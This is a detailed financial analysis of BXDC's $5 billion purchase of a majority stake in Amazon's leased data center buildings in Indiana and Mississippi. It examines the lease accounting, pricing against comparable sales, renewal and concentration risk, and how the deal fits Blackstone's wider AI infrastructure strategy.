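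Amazon's accounting is in some tension with BXDC's case to investors. BXDC argues that hyperscalers almost always renew because moving out is expensive, while Amazon needs to show that it isn't reasonably certain, today, to renew. Both can be true, since "reasonably certain" is a high standard and companies seldom conclude that a decision 12 years away meets it. But if Amazon doesn't treat the renewals as reasonably certain in its accounts, investors have reason not to take them for granted.

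If the deal qualifies as a sale, Amazon removes the buildings from its accounts and records the cash, its stake in the ventures and any gain or loss. It also records a lease liability for the rent it has committed to pay and an asset for its right to use the buildings. If it doesn't qualify, Amazon keeps the buildings in its accounts and treats the cash as a loan. The table compares these results with those of issuing an ordinary bond.

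| | $4.4 billion bond | Leaseback that counts as a sale | Leaseback that doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings in Amazon's accounts | Yes | No, only its stake in the ventures | Yes |
| New liability | $4.4 billion | About $3.5 billion | About $4.4 billion |
| Effect on free cash flow at closing | None | Up to $4.4 billion higher | None |

The sale is therefore at most partly "off balance sheet". Before 2019, an American company could leave most ordinary property leases off its balance sheet and list the future rent in the notes. Companies must now record the committed rent on the balance sheet for any lease longer than a year. Amazon would take on about $0.9 billion less in new liabilities than if it had sold a bond, and the mortgages would stay with the ventures. Credit rating agencies generally count lease liabilities when they judge how much a company owes, so they are unlikely to see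 Amazon as much less indebted because of the sale.

The effect on free cash flow may matter more to Amazon. Amazon calculates free cash flow by subtracting its spending on property, minus proceeds from property sales, from operating cash flow, so a sale could have cut the latest outflow from $42.4 billion to about $38 billion. This improvement happens only once, and the rent then reduces operating cash flow every year.

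Amazon has not said how it will account for the deal. It has not disclosed what the buildings cost, whether it will record a gain or whether it considers any renewal reasonably certain. Its third-quarter report came out on 29 October, 13 days before Amazon signed the agreement. The next likely source is the annual report, due in early 2027, though Amazon may not discuss a transaction this small separately.

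### Meta's arrangement with Blue Owl

Meta made a similar but larger deal in October 2025 for Hyperion, a data center campus it was building in Louisiana. It formed a joint venture with funds run by Blue Owl Capital to develop the campus for about $27 billion. Meta contributed land and unfinished buildings and received about $3 billion in cash. Like Amazon, Meta keeps a minority stake and rents from the venture, but the two deals divide the risk differently.

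| | Amazon and BXDC | Meta and Blue Owl |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings | Finished | Under construction |
| Investor's stake | 75.1% | 80% |
| Tenant's stake | 24.9% | 20% |
| First lease term | 12 years on average | 4 years |
| Renewals | Two of 10 years | Options to extend |
| Who bears the loss if the tenant leaves | The owners, mainly BXDC, and then the lenders | Meta, up to a cap, during the first 16 years |

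Meta can leave after only four years, but it has promised to pay the venture if the campus is worth less than a guaranteed amount when Meta leaves. This promise, called a residual value guarantee, gives investors some of the protection of a longer lease. It could also make leaving expensive for Meta.

Amazon has committed to three times as many years of rent as Meta, but its guarantee covers only the rent. Once it has paid for the first term, it can leave without compensating BXDC for any fall in the buildings' value. So although the ownership splits are almost the same, Amazon's deal moves more of the long-term risk to the investor, while Meta's short lease keeps more of the expected rent out of Meta's lease liability.

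金融界 also mentioned a similar structure between Microsoft and Blackstone, and concluded that sale-leasebacks were becoming a standard tool for hyperscalers. The Meta deal only weakly supports that conclusion, because Meta was raising money to finish a campus, whereas BXDC wants buildings that are already complete and earning rent.

### Would sales by hyperscalers double BXDC's market?

BXDC says that buying from hyperscalers doubles its market. For that to be true, hyperscalers must own $275 billion of finished American data centers, in addition to the $275 billion already in BXDC's market. Figures BXDC showed investors in August allow a rough check. The five largest hyperscalers spent about $1,008 billion on data centers from 2021 to 2025. If equipment costs two to three times as much as the building, then a quarter to a third of that money, or $250 billion to $335 billion, went into buildings.

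The claim is plausible by this measure. The true figure could be lower, because some of the buildings are abroad or unfinished and some of the spending went on equipment for buildings that hyperscalers rent. It could also be higher, because hyperscalers owned data centers before 2021 and a finished building is usually worth more than it cost.

The $275 billion estimate covers what exists rather than what is for sale, and the Amazon portfolio is less than 2% of it. A hyperscaler that can borrow at 6% has to value the other benefits of a sale highly to pay a rate that starts at 7% and rises. Pell said in an interview quoted by Rojas that the Amazon deal "creates a roadmap to do more such deals". Pressure on the sellers is also growing. D'Innocenzio reported that Alphabet, too, burned through more cash in the third quarter. But one sale doesn't show how many other owners will sell.

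The market for third-party data centers is forecast to grow from about $275 billion in 2025 to more than $1 trillion in 2030. BXDC attributed this forecast to December 2025 data from Blackstone and SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centers. Blackstone therefore supplied some of the evidence for growth in a market where it is the largest investor, and it earns higher fees if BXDC sells more shares to buy into that market. The forecast may still be right, but outsiders can't check the part that comes from Blackstone's private data.

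BXDC has given different figures for the market's growth. The August presentation shows the market growing fourfold, while Quartr reported from the prospectus that it would triple to $1 trillion. On the August earnings call, Pell said the sector would double over the next several years. These figures may cover different periods or define the market differently. Growth from $275 billion to $1 trillion would be an increase of about 3.6 times, or almost 30% a year for five years.

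At BXDC's assumed $15 million a megawatt, that growth would take about 48,000 megawatts of new third-party data centers, or 9,700 a year. Tenants in the United States leased 13,416 megawatts in 2025, according to the same presentation, so demand at that level would be enough. Building the data centers would be harder than leasing them. The presentation says new applications for power now take more than seven years in top markets, and some critical components take more than three. BXDC argues that these delays will raise rents, but they also make it harder to deliver so many buildings by 2030.

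The forecast also depends on price. If the average building were worth $7.7 million a megawatt, like Amazon's shells, the market would need about 130,000 megawatts in total to reach $1 trillion, instead of 67,000.

金融界 reported that SemiAnalysis had cut its forecast of worldwide spending on AI chips in 2030 by 40%, from $1.531 trillion to $923 billion, and its 2028 forecast by 28%. 金融界 didn't date the cut, so the December data may already reflect it. If they don't, and growth in the American data center market shrank in proportion, that market would be about $710 billion in 2030, still more than twice its 2025 size.

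If demand for AI fell, hyperscalers could even sell more buildings, to raise cash from sites they no longer expected to need. BXDC would then have more sellers to choose from, but less reason to expect them to renew their leases.

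## Are the terms good for BXDC's shareholders?

In August, BXDC told investors its criteria for acquisitions, which it calls its "buy box". The Amazon purchase meets all of them except, arguably, the one on location. The table compares the criteria with the terms BXDC signed in November.

| | Buy box | Amazon purchase | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings | Newly built | 13 newly built | Yes |
| Value of each building | $250 million to $1.5 billion or more | $385 million on average | Yes, near the low end |
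| Capacity of each building | 20 to 100 megawatts | 50 megawatts on average | Yes |
| Markets | Primarily Tier 1 | Northern Indiana and Mississippi | Doubtful |
| Tenants | Top hyperscalers with strong credit | Amazon, rated AA | Yes |
| Lease type | Primarily triple-net | Triple-net | Yes |
| Average lease length | 10 to 20 years | 12 years | Yes, near the low end |
| Yearly rent increase | 2.0% to 3.0% | 2.75% | Yes, in the upper half |
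| Initial yield | 5.75% to 7.00% or higher | 7.0% | Yes, near the high end |

An endnote in the presentation applies the size range to each building. Sightline Climate's *Blackstone sets the standard for data center exits*, which described the criteria as BXDC first filed them, instead treated the dollar range as a limit on each acquisition. The $5.0 billion portfolio would far exceed that limit.

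BXDC set the range with more expensive buildings in mind. At the $15 million a megawatt it assumed, a 50-megawatt building would be worth $750 million, about twice the average here. At Amazon's $7.7 million a megawatt, any building under about 32 megawatts would fall below the $250 million minimum. One or two of the 13 might be that small, but BXDC has published only the averages.

### Northern Indiana and Mississippi as markets

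BXDC sorts data center markets into three tiers. Tier 1 markets are large and established, Tier 2 are secondary and growing, and Tier 3 are small or emerging. Sightline Climate gives Northern Virginia, Phoenix and Ohio as examples of Tier 1.

Other data center markets are usually compared with Northern Virginia. CRE Daily's *Blackstone Sells $3.5B Stake in Virginia Data Centers*, citing the property firm CBRE, reports that the region had more than 3,500 megawatts of rentable data centers in early 2026 and led the country in newly occupied space and planned supply, ahead of Dallas and Silicon Valley. A landlord who loses a tenant there can approach many others, but also competes with more new buildings.

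Whether northern Indiana counts as a Tier 1 market depends on whether it is part of the Chicago market. In the 8-K, Blackstone Digital Infrastructure Trust includes the campus in the greater Chicago market, which is large and long established. If that is fair, and if the 13 buildings are worth about the same, then roughly 69% of the portfolio is in a Tier 1 market, which is enough to justify the word "primarily". But 金融界 puts neither location among the country's primary markets and calls them emerging areas that attract projects with land, power and favorable policies.

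Mississippi is hard to place above Tier 3 because much of the demand there seems to come from Amazon itself. *Real Estate Market Pulse* (2026), a digest of property news, reported in April that the company had committed $25 billion to data centers in the state, with $300 million of grid upgrades. That is an encouraging sign that Amazon will stay, but much less encouraging about whether anyone else would want the buildings.

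On the *Q2 2026 Blackstone Digital Infrastructure Trust Inc Earnings Call*, Ari Klein of BMO Capital Markets asked whether BXDC would go beyond Tier 1 markets to buy from hyperscalers. Pell replied that BXDC was "very focused" on investing the IPO money according to the acquisition criteria it had set out. Three months later, BXDC committed nearly all of that money to a portfolio with at least four buildings outside Tier 1 markets.

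BXDC used the word "primarily," which allows exceptions, and said in an endnote that it may buy "some assets" that don't meet the criteria. But this wording suggests a few exceptions within a larger portfolio, which BXDC doesn't yet have.

### The price beside other sales

Pell told investors in August that close to $30 billion of comparable data centers had recently sold at cap rates in the low to mid 6% range. BXDC is buying at 7.0%. If other buyers would accept 6.25% on the Amazon buildings, the $350 million of income would be worth $5.6 billion, which is $600 million more than at 7.0%. BXDC's 75% share of that gain would be about $450 million, or $4.48 a share, a large early gain for a trust whose shares were trading at $16.68.

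BXDC may have found a bargain. Few buyers can put $1.9 billion of cash into one purchase, and sellers often accept a lower price for a quick sale of a whole portfolio. 金融界 also quotes Pell as saying that BXDC reached the deal directly with Amazon, so it may have faced less competition than in an auction.

But the buildings in Pell's comparison may not have been powered shells in Indiana or Mississippi. A large sale announced in June allows a more detailed comparison. Blackstone (2026) said that some of its other funds were selling their interest in three Northern Virginia data centers to Digital Realty, a large data center REIT.

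| | Amazon buildings | Northern Virginia buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the whole portfolio | $5.0 billion | $7.8 billion |
| Capacity | 647 megawatts | 288 megawatts |
| Value per megawatt | $7.7 million | $27.1 million |
| Initial cap rate | 7.0% | Over 6.5% |
| Leases | 12 years on average | 15 years |
| Yearly rent increase | 2.75% | 3.6% |
| Tenants | 1 | 3 |
| Tenant credit rating | AA | AA- on average |
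| Condition | Finished | Fully leased, with completion and rent due in 2027 and 2028 |

The Virginia buildings are worth three and a half times as much per megawatt. Location explains some of that. Most of the rest is probably equipment, since a landlord who supplies cooling and backup power spends more and charges more. 金融界 gives a range of $7 million to $12 million a megawatt for recent hyperscale sales in North America, which would put the Amazon buildings toward the bottom and the Virginia ones far above the top. (It also calculates $5.8 million a megawatt for BXDC's stake, but that divides three quarters of the value by all of the capacity.)

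The gap in cap rates, about half a point, looks like a discount for BXDC. The rent increases more than cancel it. If a building's value rises in step with its rent, the owner's yearly return before debt is the initial yield plus the rate of increase:

Amazon buildings: 7.0% + 2.75% = 9.75%

Virginia buildings: 6.5% + 3.6% = 10.1%

Digital Realty has to wait for its rent because construction isn't finished, and if the landlord owns the cooling equipment, it will eventually have to pay to replace it. Even so, a buyer who looked past the first year could reasonably have preferred the Virginia buildings at 6.5% to the Amazon buildings at 7.0%. The Virginia buildings also have three more years of committed rent and are in a location where other tenants are easier to find.

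Amazon's choice to sell these two campuses, out of the many data centers it owns, is another reason to doubt that it sold too cheaply. It knows far better than any buyer which sites it expects to need in the 2040s, and it didn't need to accept a poor price because it can borrow at about 6%. Its decision to keep 24.9% is some reassurance because it will share in any loss, but a quarter of the loss would be small for a company of its size.

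Debt doesn't explain the 7.0% cap rate, because cap rates are calculated before interest. But mortgages for half the buildings' value double the effect on shareholders of any mistake about what the buildings will be worth later, so shareholders should want more than a fair price for the buildings alone.

### Twelve years of rent

Amazon has committed to pay rent for 12 years on average. The first year's rent is 7.0% of the portfolio's value, and it rises 2.75% a year, so the total is:

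7.0% × (1.0275¹² − 1) ÷ 0.0275 ≈ 98% of the value

Amazon's guaranteed payments take 12 years to return almost all of the purchase price, so any profit has to come from the buildings.

How much the buildings have to contribute depends on the return an investor wants. Suppose that someone bought the whole portfolio for $5.0 billion without debt and wanted to earn 7% a year. To that investor, a dollar that arrives in one year is worth about 93 cents today, and a dollar that arrives in 12 years is worth 44 cents. On that basis, and with each year's rent arriving at the end of the year, the rent is worth:

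7.0% × [1 − (1.0275 ÷ 1.07)¹²] ÷ (7.0% − 2.75%) ≈ 63.4% of the value

The other 36.6% must come from the residual value, what the buildings are worth when the lease ends. Since the investor has to wait 12 years for it, the amount needed grows at 7% a year in the meantime:

36.6% × 1.07¹² ≈ 82% of the value

So the buildings must still be worth about $4.1 billion at the end of 2038. With inflation at 2.5% a year, that would be about 61% of today's value in real terms. If rent kept rising at the same rate, Amazon would owe about $485 million in the thirteenth year. At a 7% cap rate, income of $288 million would make the buildings worth $4.1 billion, so Amazon or a new tenant could pay 40% less than that year's scheduled rent and the investor would still earn 7%.

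In a worse but plausible case, Amazon moves out and the buildings sell for half of today's value, or $2.5 billion. The investor without debt would then earn 4.9% a year, less than the roughly 6% available on a long Amazon bond, which carries no risk from the buildings.

BXDC would do worse, because the sale price would only just repay the mortgages. If the mortgages charged 5.5% interest and no principal were repaid before the sale, BXDC would collect about $2.4 billion over the 12 years on the $1.88 billion it put in and receive nothing from the sale. Its return would be 3.9% a year, and the trust's own costs of around $34 million a year would reduce that to about 1%.

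By the same arithmetic, a buyer who accepted a 6.25% cap rate on otherwise identical leases would need the buildings to keep 98% of their value to earn 7%. BXDC needs them to keep only 82% because its cap rate is three quarters of a point higher. The higher rate therefore lets BXDC absorb an additional loss of about 15% of the purchase price, or roughly $770 million, and still earn 7%.

How good the terms are depends largely on whether shells in Indiana and Mississippi will lose that much more of their value by 2038 than the typical buildings in Pell's $30 billion. They plausibly could. Scarce land supports the price of an old data center in Northern Virginia even if nobody wants the building, and these campuses have much less of that protection. The 7.0% therefore looks more like fair compensation for a riskier location than a bargain, though it isn't a bad price for an owner who expects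 Amazon to stay.

### What the buildings could be worth in 2038

*BXDC's $5 Billion AWS Deal Runs on $1.9 Billion of Cash* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) argues that the buildings' value after the twelfth year depends on their power contracts. This is probably the most important thing investors don't yet know about the purchase.

A data center needs a physical connection to the grid and a contract under which the utility agrees to supply a given amount of power. The joint ventures will own at least part of the connection. The contract may be in Amazon's name, as it often is when the tenant pays the electricity bill directly. If the right to the power stays with the site, a new tenant could start installing equipment as soon as Amazon left. If Amazon could give up that right or move it to another campus, the joint ventures might have to wait for the utility to supply power again before a new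 tenant could run a data center there.

金融界 is more optimistic. It argues that the price rests mainly on scarce grid access. New high-voltage lines take an average of ten years to build and substations have long queues, so it expects tenants to keep seeking buildings that already have power. This is a good argument about today's market, but it holds for 2038 only if the joint ventures keep the power and the grid is still short of it.

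These shells should lose less value with age than fully equipped data centers would. Chillers and generators wear out, but in a powered shell they usually belong to the tenant. The land, structure and grid connection don't have to change with each new generation of chips. Reports differ on the cooling equipment, which 金融界 lists among the things Amazon is selling. If that is right, the joint ventures will own some equipment that wears out, though Amazon will pay for its upkeep during the leases. Rising construction costs also make existing shells more valuable, because new ones are more expensive to build. Pell said in August that land, power commitments and construction had all become more expensive.

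The data centers' design can still become outdated. Newer AI computers pack more power and heat into each row, which may require heavier floors or different pipework. The two campuses, which have 647 megawatts between them, could also look small if customers come to want much larger sites. MSCI, a financial data company, describes a fast-growing list of American data center projects, including a 1,000-megawatt AWS facility under construction in North Carolina and a planned 11,000-megawatt project.

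The value would also depend on who replaced Amazon. Among the main data center tenants, Microsoft had the highest possible credit rating in February 2026, according to a Columbia Business School slide deck. CoreWeave, a newer company that rents out AI computing, was rated B+ by S&P, well below investment grade. A landlord who had to accept a tenant like CoreWeave might get the same rent, but buyers would pay less for the building and lenders would lend less against it.

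(The same slides show that the two big rating agencies don't quite agree on Amazon. Moody's has it at A1, two steps below the equivalent of S&P's AA. BXDC cites the S&P rating. Neither grade suggests any serious doubt about the rent.)

### Vacancy and rents

Data center space is very scarce. Blackstone Digital Infrastructure Trust shows that the American vacancy rate fell from 10.2% in 2019 to 1.3% in 2025. Pell told investors that it was about 1% in the first quarter of 2026, and 0.4% in BXDC's target markets. Average hyperscale rents slightly more than doubled between 2021 and 2025, an increase of about 20% a year.

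The 0.4% figure covers the markets where BXDC planned to buy, so it is of little use for judging Mississippi. The rent figures are for spaces of 5 to 10 megawatts, much smaller than Amazon's buildings, and the 2025 figure was a forecast. BXDC advertises rent growth of 22% over the past year, but according to an endnote, the 2026 data come from leases recently signed by QTS, Blackstone's own data center company. Tenants did agree to those rents, but the data cover only one landlord and are not a market average.

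A tight market in 2026 is also weak evidence that the market will be tight in 2038. Vacancy was above 10% only seven years ago, and it could rise again just as quickly. Pell expects American tenants to lease more than 20,000 megawatts this year, up from about 13,000 last year, and most of that space has yet to open.

The industry may build fewer data centers than it has promised, or build them late, which would help BXDC because its buildings are already finished. On the August call, Brendan Lynch of Barclays asked about residents' growing opposition to data centers, and Pell agreed that there would be even more construction without it. Gordon Bell of the consulting firm EY-Parthenon, quoted in Bisnow, thinks the industry's largest risk is execution, because no operator has built at this scale and speed before. If the industry does build everything it has promised, BXDC's buildings will compete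 with many newer ones by the time Amazon makes its decision.

### Will Amazon renew?

There are strong reasons to expect Amazon to stay in the buildings. The equipment inside makes moving out expensive and risky, and Amazon would have to find the same amount of power somewhere else. Its large investments in both states suggest it wants to be there for a long time, and data centers in the same region work better together.

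Rent could be another. If market rents grow by 5% a year while Amazon's rent rises by 2.75%, Amazon will be paying about 23% less than the market rate by the end of the first term. Whether it could keep that discount depends on how the leases set rent for the renewal periods, which BXDC didn't explain in its 8-K summary. If the rent continues to rise by 2.75% a year, Amazon would surely renew and keep the discount. If the rent resets to the market rate, the joint ventures would benefit from the higher market rents.

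The option favors Amazon, which can use it if rents are high, or let it lapse and offer to stay for less if they are low. 金融界 expects Amazon to have the stronger bargaining position after the twelfth year, because few other tenants could use a whole campus in these places. Amazon may be less likely to refuse to renew than to ask for a 30% rent cut that BXDC, with mortgages to refinance, has to accept. By the calculation above, an investor without debt could accept that cut and still earn 7%.

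Moving will also cost Amazon less in 2038 than it would now. By then Amazon will have replaced its servers at least once, and the cooling and electrical systems will be 12 years old. If Amazon has to buy a lot of new equipment anyway, it can put that equipment in a new building. It is putting up many new buildings in both states, so it may not have to move far.

Another risk is that demand for AI falls. Columbia Business School describes outside landlords as "residual claimants on hyperscalers' demand for compute". Hyperscalers own much of their capacity and rent the rest, so if they need less, they will tend to fill their own buildings first and give up rented ones as the leases expire. A moderate fall in demand for computing could therefore cause a steep fall in demand for rented space.

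Pell sees no sign of this. When Lynch asked what it would mean if Meta started leasing spare computing capacity to the AI company Anthropic, Pell said that "the world has run out of compute". Spending supports him so far. The five largest hyperscalers expect to spend $804 billion on data centers this year, nearly nine times as much as in 2021.

Pell's own forecast is less bullish than he made it sound. He said BXDC expected hyperscalers to spend about $3 trillion over the next five years. That averages $600 billion a year, a quarter less than this year's figure. He may have been speaking loosely, or the two numbers may measure different things. If spending did slow, rents probably wouldn't keep rising by 20% a year, though the slowdown alone wouldn't empty any buildings.

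Pell also said that BXDC was "pretty agnostic" about whether tenants use its buildings for training AI models or for inference, which means running them for users. That is easy to accept in Northern Virginia, where a building suits almost any customer, but a remote campus is a bigger bet on one kind of work. Training can happen wherever there is cheap power, while many services for users work best close to cities and major networks. If the Mississippi campus mainly suits training, its value in 2038 will depend on whether companies still train models at this scale and want to do it there.

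### One tenant on two campuses

After closing, all of BXDC's rent will come from Amazon. Relying on one tenant becomes a serious problem when the leases end, but it isn't one during the first term, because Amazon is about as likely to pay as any company in the world.

Suppose each of the 13 buildings had a one-in-five chance of losing its tenant. If 13 unrelated companies rented them, BXDC should expect two or three buildings to become vacant, and the chance of more than half becoming vacant would be less than 1%. With Amazon as the only tenant, the reasons for leaving one building would often apply to all of them, so the chance of more than half becoming vacant could be close to one in five. The average number of vacancies is the same in both cases, but BXDC could survive them much more comfortably with 13 tenants than with one.

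The leases end at different times, which gives BXDC some protection because Amazon will probably make several decisions over a few years. But the buildings are on only two campuses, which increases the risk. A new state tax on data centers, a dispute with a utility or a water shortage in northern Indiana could affect nine buildings at once.

Forman, BXDC's chief investment officer, told investors in August that the company had more opportunities than capital and "the luxury of choice". With its IPO cash and mortgages at its 40% target, BXDC could have bought about $3.2 billion of property, enough for eight buildings like these from several sellers with different tenants. That portfolio would have taken longer to assemble and, if Pell's cap rates are typical, would have yielded less. BXDC chose to invest quickly at a higher yield and accept the concentration.

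BXDC's concentration in Amazon buildings will be slow to reduce. BXDC would have to buy another $3.76 billion of other property to bring the Amazon buildings down to half of its portfolio. If it borrowed 40% of that, it would need about $2.3 billion of new equity, more than it raised in the IPO. David Guarino of Green Street, a property research firm, asked in August whether a wave of AI and data center companies going public would make it harder for BXDC to raise money in 2027. Pell, speaking when the shares were at about $20, didn't think so, because he considers BXDC's simple plan different from theirs.

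### The reaction in the market

BXDC announced the purchase before the stock market opened on 16 November. Its shares rose 6.2% in early trading, or more than 8% by another account, according to 金融界's *黑石数字基础设施信托收购AWS合资企业75%股权 估值约50亿美元* (2026). At the day's high they were up more than 9%. BXDC also reported third-quarter results that morning, which beat analysts' expectations by a cent or two a share, so the purchase may not explain the whole rise.

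The 9% rise in BXDC's shares added about $150 million to its market value, a third of the $450 million that shareholders would have gained if the buildings were worth $5.6 billion. Investors evidently preferred the purchase to waiting another quarter, but they didn't treat it as a great bargain. At around $18.20, the shares still traded about 6% below BXDC's cash per share, compared with 13% the day before. 金融界 called the reaction a cautious vote of approval.

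The published analyst ratings predate the deal, so they are opinions about BXDC's plan and manager. Rich counted seven recommendations to buy, six to hold and one to sell. Citigroup's $20 target is only what IPO investors paid. BMO, whose analyst had asked about markets outside Tier 1, lowered its target from $23 to $22 on the day of that call. It rated the shares "market perform", meaning it expected them to do about as well as the market. Weiss Ratings already had the shares at "sell" and cut its grade within that category in September, when BXDC still owned only cash.

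## How does the purchase fit Blackstone's aim in AI infrastructure?

The Irish Times' *Blackstone Reit to buy Amazon data centres in $5bn deal* (2026) introduced the purchase by mentioning Blackstone's aim to become one of the largest backers of AI infrastructure, but didn't attribute that aim to anyone at the firm. Blackstone's executives talk as if the firm has already achieved it.

### What Blackstone claims to be largest at

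Blackstone's claims about its rank in AI infrastructure have varied. On its first-quarter investor call in April, Blackstone (2026) said it believed it had become "the largest investor in AI-related infrastructure in the world". The May announcement of its venture with Google, reproduced in TechIntelPro's *Blackstone and Google Form Joint Venture for New TPU Cloud* (2026), called Blackstone "the largest global provider of data centers". On the second-quarter call in July, Blackstone (2026) said it had built the world's largest data center development business, but called itself only "one of the largest private capital providers" in AI.

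The April claim is too broad if it covers companies that build data centers for themselves. Amazon alone expects to spend $220 billion on capital investment this year, more than the value of all Blackstone's data centers. Amazon's figure includes chips and warehouses, but it covers only one year. Blackstone could well be the largest among firms that invest other people's money in data centers and rent them out. Its executives gave no figures for rivals when they made these claims, so investors have to take the ranking on trust.

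In July, Schwarzman valued Blackstone's data centers, including those under construction, at $185 billion, up from $130 billion at the start of the year. This is a total value, so it is much larger than the amount Blackstone's investors have put in, and he didn't say how much belongs to outside partners. *Blackstone går all in på AI* (Stenlund, 2026), a Swedish article based on a Bloomberg report, gave a July figure of $200 billion including debt and unfinished projects, compared with $55 billion in June 2024. The two July figures may use different definitions. By either figure, the portfolio more than tripled in about two years, though some of that growth comes from Blackstone valuing what it already owned more highly.

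Leasing is a better test of Blackstone's position because tenants have to agree to it. Gray forecast that Blackstone would sign 6 gigawatts of leases in 2026, according to Podcast Digest's *How Blackstone Is Thinking About IPOs, Hard Assets & AI Investing*. Pell expects American tenants to lease a little over 20 gigawatts this year. Blackstone's 6 gigawatts would be just under 30% of that, but some of its leases are in Europe and Asia, so its American share must be lower. Even a 15% share would make it a very large landlord.

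Gray said in July that Blackstone also had 15 gigawatts of undeveloped sites with planning permission and access to power, enough for $200 billion of data centers. Industrial Info Resources' *Blackstone Upbeat on Long-Term Outlook for U.S. Data Centers* gives an outside count of nearly $150 billion of active and proposed American projects. That supports the general scale of Gray's figure, but some proposed projects will never open.

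### From QTS to Google's chips

Blackstone bought QTS, then a listed REIT, for about $10 billion in 2021 and took it private. This was more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. QTS owned land for future data centers, and demand after ChatGPT was so strong that the land ran out in 18 months, Stenlund reported. QTS has since become Blackstone's largest single source of gains.

In 2024, Blackstone led the purchase of AirTrunk for A$24 billion, or $16.1 billion according to SiliconANGLE (2026). AirTrunk is an Australian data center company with sites across the Asia-Pacific region. The Canadian pension investor CPP Investments took a minority stake. If Blackstone counts its partners' shares, a total such as the $185 billion includes the full value of companies bought in deals like this.

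Blackstone also lends to companies that buy AI chips. In 2024 it led a $7.5 billion loan to CoreWeave, which has a B+ credit rating. This year Blackstone formed a financing platform with the chip designer Broadcom and another investment firm. The platform started with $35 billion for one gigawatt of computing, which Schwarzman called the largest private credit investment in history. Lenders are repaid before owners, but chips lose value much faster than buildings, so borrowers have to repay these loans quickly.

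Blackstone's venture with Google takes it further from property. Blackstone (2026) announced in May that it would put $5 billion of equity into a new American company that rents out computing on Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), chips designed for AI. Previously, customers could rent these chips in the cloud only from Google. The company, Crux AI, plans to have its first 500 megawatts running in 2027. Blackstone will be the majority owner, and the investment totals $25 billion including debt, according to Bloomberg's *Google, Blackstone to Create AI Cloud Firm With In-House Chips* (2026).

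Campbell, in *Inside Blackstone’s Bid to Rule Over AI Financing*, described the $5 billion as money to buy 500 megawatts of Google's chips. It can only be a first payment toward them. Gray estimated that 6 gigawatts of leases would require about $100 billion of data centers and $200 billion of chips, or $50 million a megawatt in total:

($100 billion + $200 billion) ÷ 6,000 megawatts = $50 million a megawatt

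At that rate, 500 megawatts would cost $25 billion, the same as Bloomberg's figure. About $17 billion of it would be for chips.

If Blackstone provides $5 billion of the $25 billion and lenders provide the rest, debt covers 80% of the cost, compared with 50% for BXDC's Amazon buildings. If Crux's assets then lost a fifth of their value, its owners' investment would be wiped out on paper. Chips could easily lose that much value in a year or two, so Crux has to earn back its money while the chips are still worth renting.

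The table shows how the risks differ across Blackstone's AI businesses.

| Business | What the investors own | What could go badly wrong |
|---|---|---|
| QTS and AirTrunk | Land, construction projects and finished data centers | Building costs rise, or tenants stop signing new leases |
| Loans to computing companies | Debt, often with chips as security | The borrower fails after the chips have lost value |
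| Google venture | A company that rents out computing | The price of computing falls, or better chips arrive |
| BXDC | Finished buildings with a long lease | Amazon leaves and the buildings are worth much less |

Blackstone has also invested in OpenAI and Anthropic, and in gas pipelines, utilities and other power businesses. In July it announced a $5.3 billion investment with the pipeline company Williams for projects that will supply electricity to data centers. Blackstone's shareholders have some exposure to all of these investments, while BXDC's investors have exposure only to what is listed in the last row of the table.

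### A small purchase with a new kind of money

The Amazon portfolio is small by Blackstone's standards:

| Measure | Blackstone | Amazon portfolio | Amazon portfolio as a percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of data centers, July 2026 | $185 billion | $5.0 billion | 2.7% |
| Sites with power and permission | 15,000 megawatts | 647 megawatts | 4.3% |
| Leases expected in 2026 | 6,000 megawatts | 647 megawatts | 10.8% |

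Blackstone's data centers grew in value by $55 billion in the first half of 2026, or about $2.1 billion a week. BXDC is buying 75% of an Amazon portfolio whose total value is less than two and a half weeks of that growth.

BXDC's fees are smaller still. Blackstone collected $3.0 billion in fees in the second quarter. At a market value of $1.6 billion, BXDC would pay Blackstone about $4 million a quarter, or 0.13% of that total. Even if BXDC grew to $25 billion, its management fee of $250 million a year would be about 2% of Blackstone's fee revenue at the second-quarter rate.

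BXDC matters more to Blackstone as a long-term owner. Many private property funds must sell what they own and return the money after about ten years, so they do best by developing a building, leasing it and selling it. BREIT has no end date, but it may need cash to buy out departing investors. BXDC has neither constraint, so it can hold a building for the full length of a lease and beyond.

Individuals could already own Blackstone's data centers through BREIT. By mid-2026, data centers made up 27% of BREIT's portfolio. Its net asset value was $57 billion, so its data centers are worth at least $15 billion, several times BXDC's share of the Amazon buildings. BXDC is new because it is a listed company that owns only finished data centers and can buy them from hyperscalers.

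Gray described this opportunity in July, almost four months before BXDC signed with Amazon. He told investors that hyperscalers had "an enormous amount of data centers" on their balance sheets and would sell some as they needed more capital. He expected a large property market to develop, as one had for mobile phone masts. Phone companies used to own most of their masts, then sold or leased them to specialist landlords and rented back the space they needed. In 2015, for example, American Tower paid Verizon about $5 billion for the rights to more than 11,000 masts. Bartlett, now an independent director of BXDC, was American Tower's finance chief at the time.

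The comparison with phone masts supports the idea that large companies will give up property they depend on, but it overstates the returns BXDC can expect. A mast has room for several phone companies, so its owner can add a second or third tenant at little extra cost. Amazon is renting all 13 buildings in full, so BXDC has no space for a second tenant.

The purchase therefore gives Blackstone an example of a hyperscaler selling to a listed trust, which it can show to other potential sellers such as Microsoft or Google. They can now see what the seller received, how long it had to commit to renting and how much control it kept. But BXDC would need new money for another purchase of this size, and its share price was still too low after the announcement for it to raise that money on good terms, so Blackstone hasn't yet shown that the stock market will keep funding such a trust.

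### What the Virginia sale shows

Blackstone's other funds already had buyers for their data centers before BXDC made its first purchase. On 30 June, Blackstone and Digital Realty announced the sale of the funds' stake in the three Northern Virginia buildings, which are worth $7.8 billion in total. CRE Daily put the price of the stake at $3.5 billion. The price is lower than the buildings' value because Blackstone sold only part of them, and presumably also because the buyer will pay much of the remaining construction cost.

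The sellers were Blackstone's real estate funds, its infrastructure funds and its Tactical Opportunities group, which invests in many kinds of assets. Digital Realty already owned part of the buildings. The buildings had tenants but weren't finished, so the sale shows that a signed lease can be enough to attract a buyer before a building opens.

On the July call, Schwarzman said Blackstone had recently made a "multibillion-dollar gain" by selling a stake in fully leased data centers that were under construction. He didn't name the buyer, but the description fits the Digital Realty sale. If the gain was at least $2 billion and Blackstone received the full $3.5 billion, its funds had invested no more than $1.5 billion and more than doubled their money.

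A simplified example shows how a developer can earn so much. Suppose a data center costs $100 million to build and a tenant agrees to pay $9 million a year in net rent. A buyer who accepts a 6.5% cap rate will pay:

$9 million ÷ 6.5% ≈ $138 million

The developer makes $38 million before financing costs. If it borrowed $60 million and put in $40 million of its own, it almost doubles its money.
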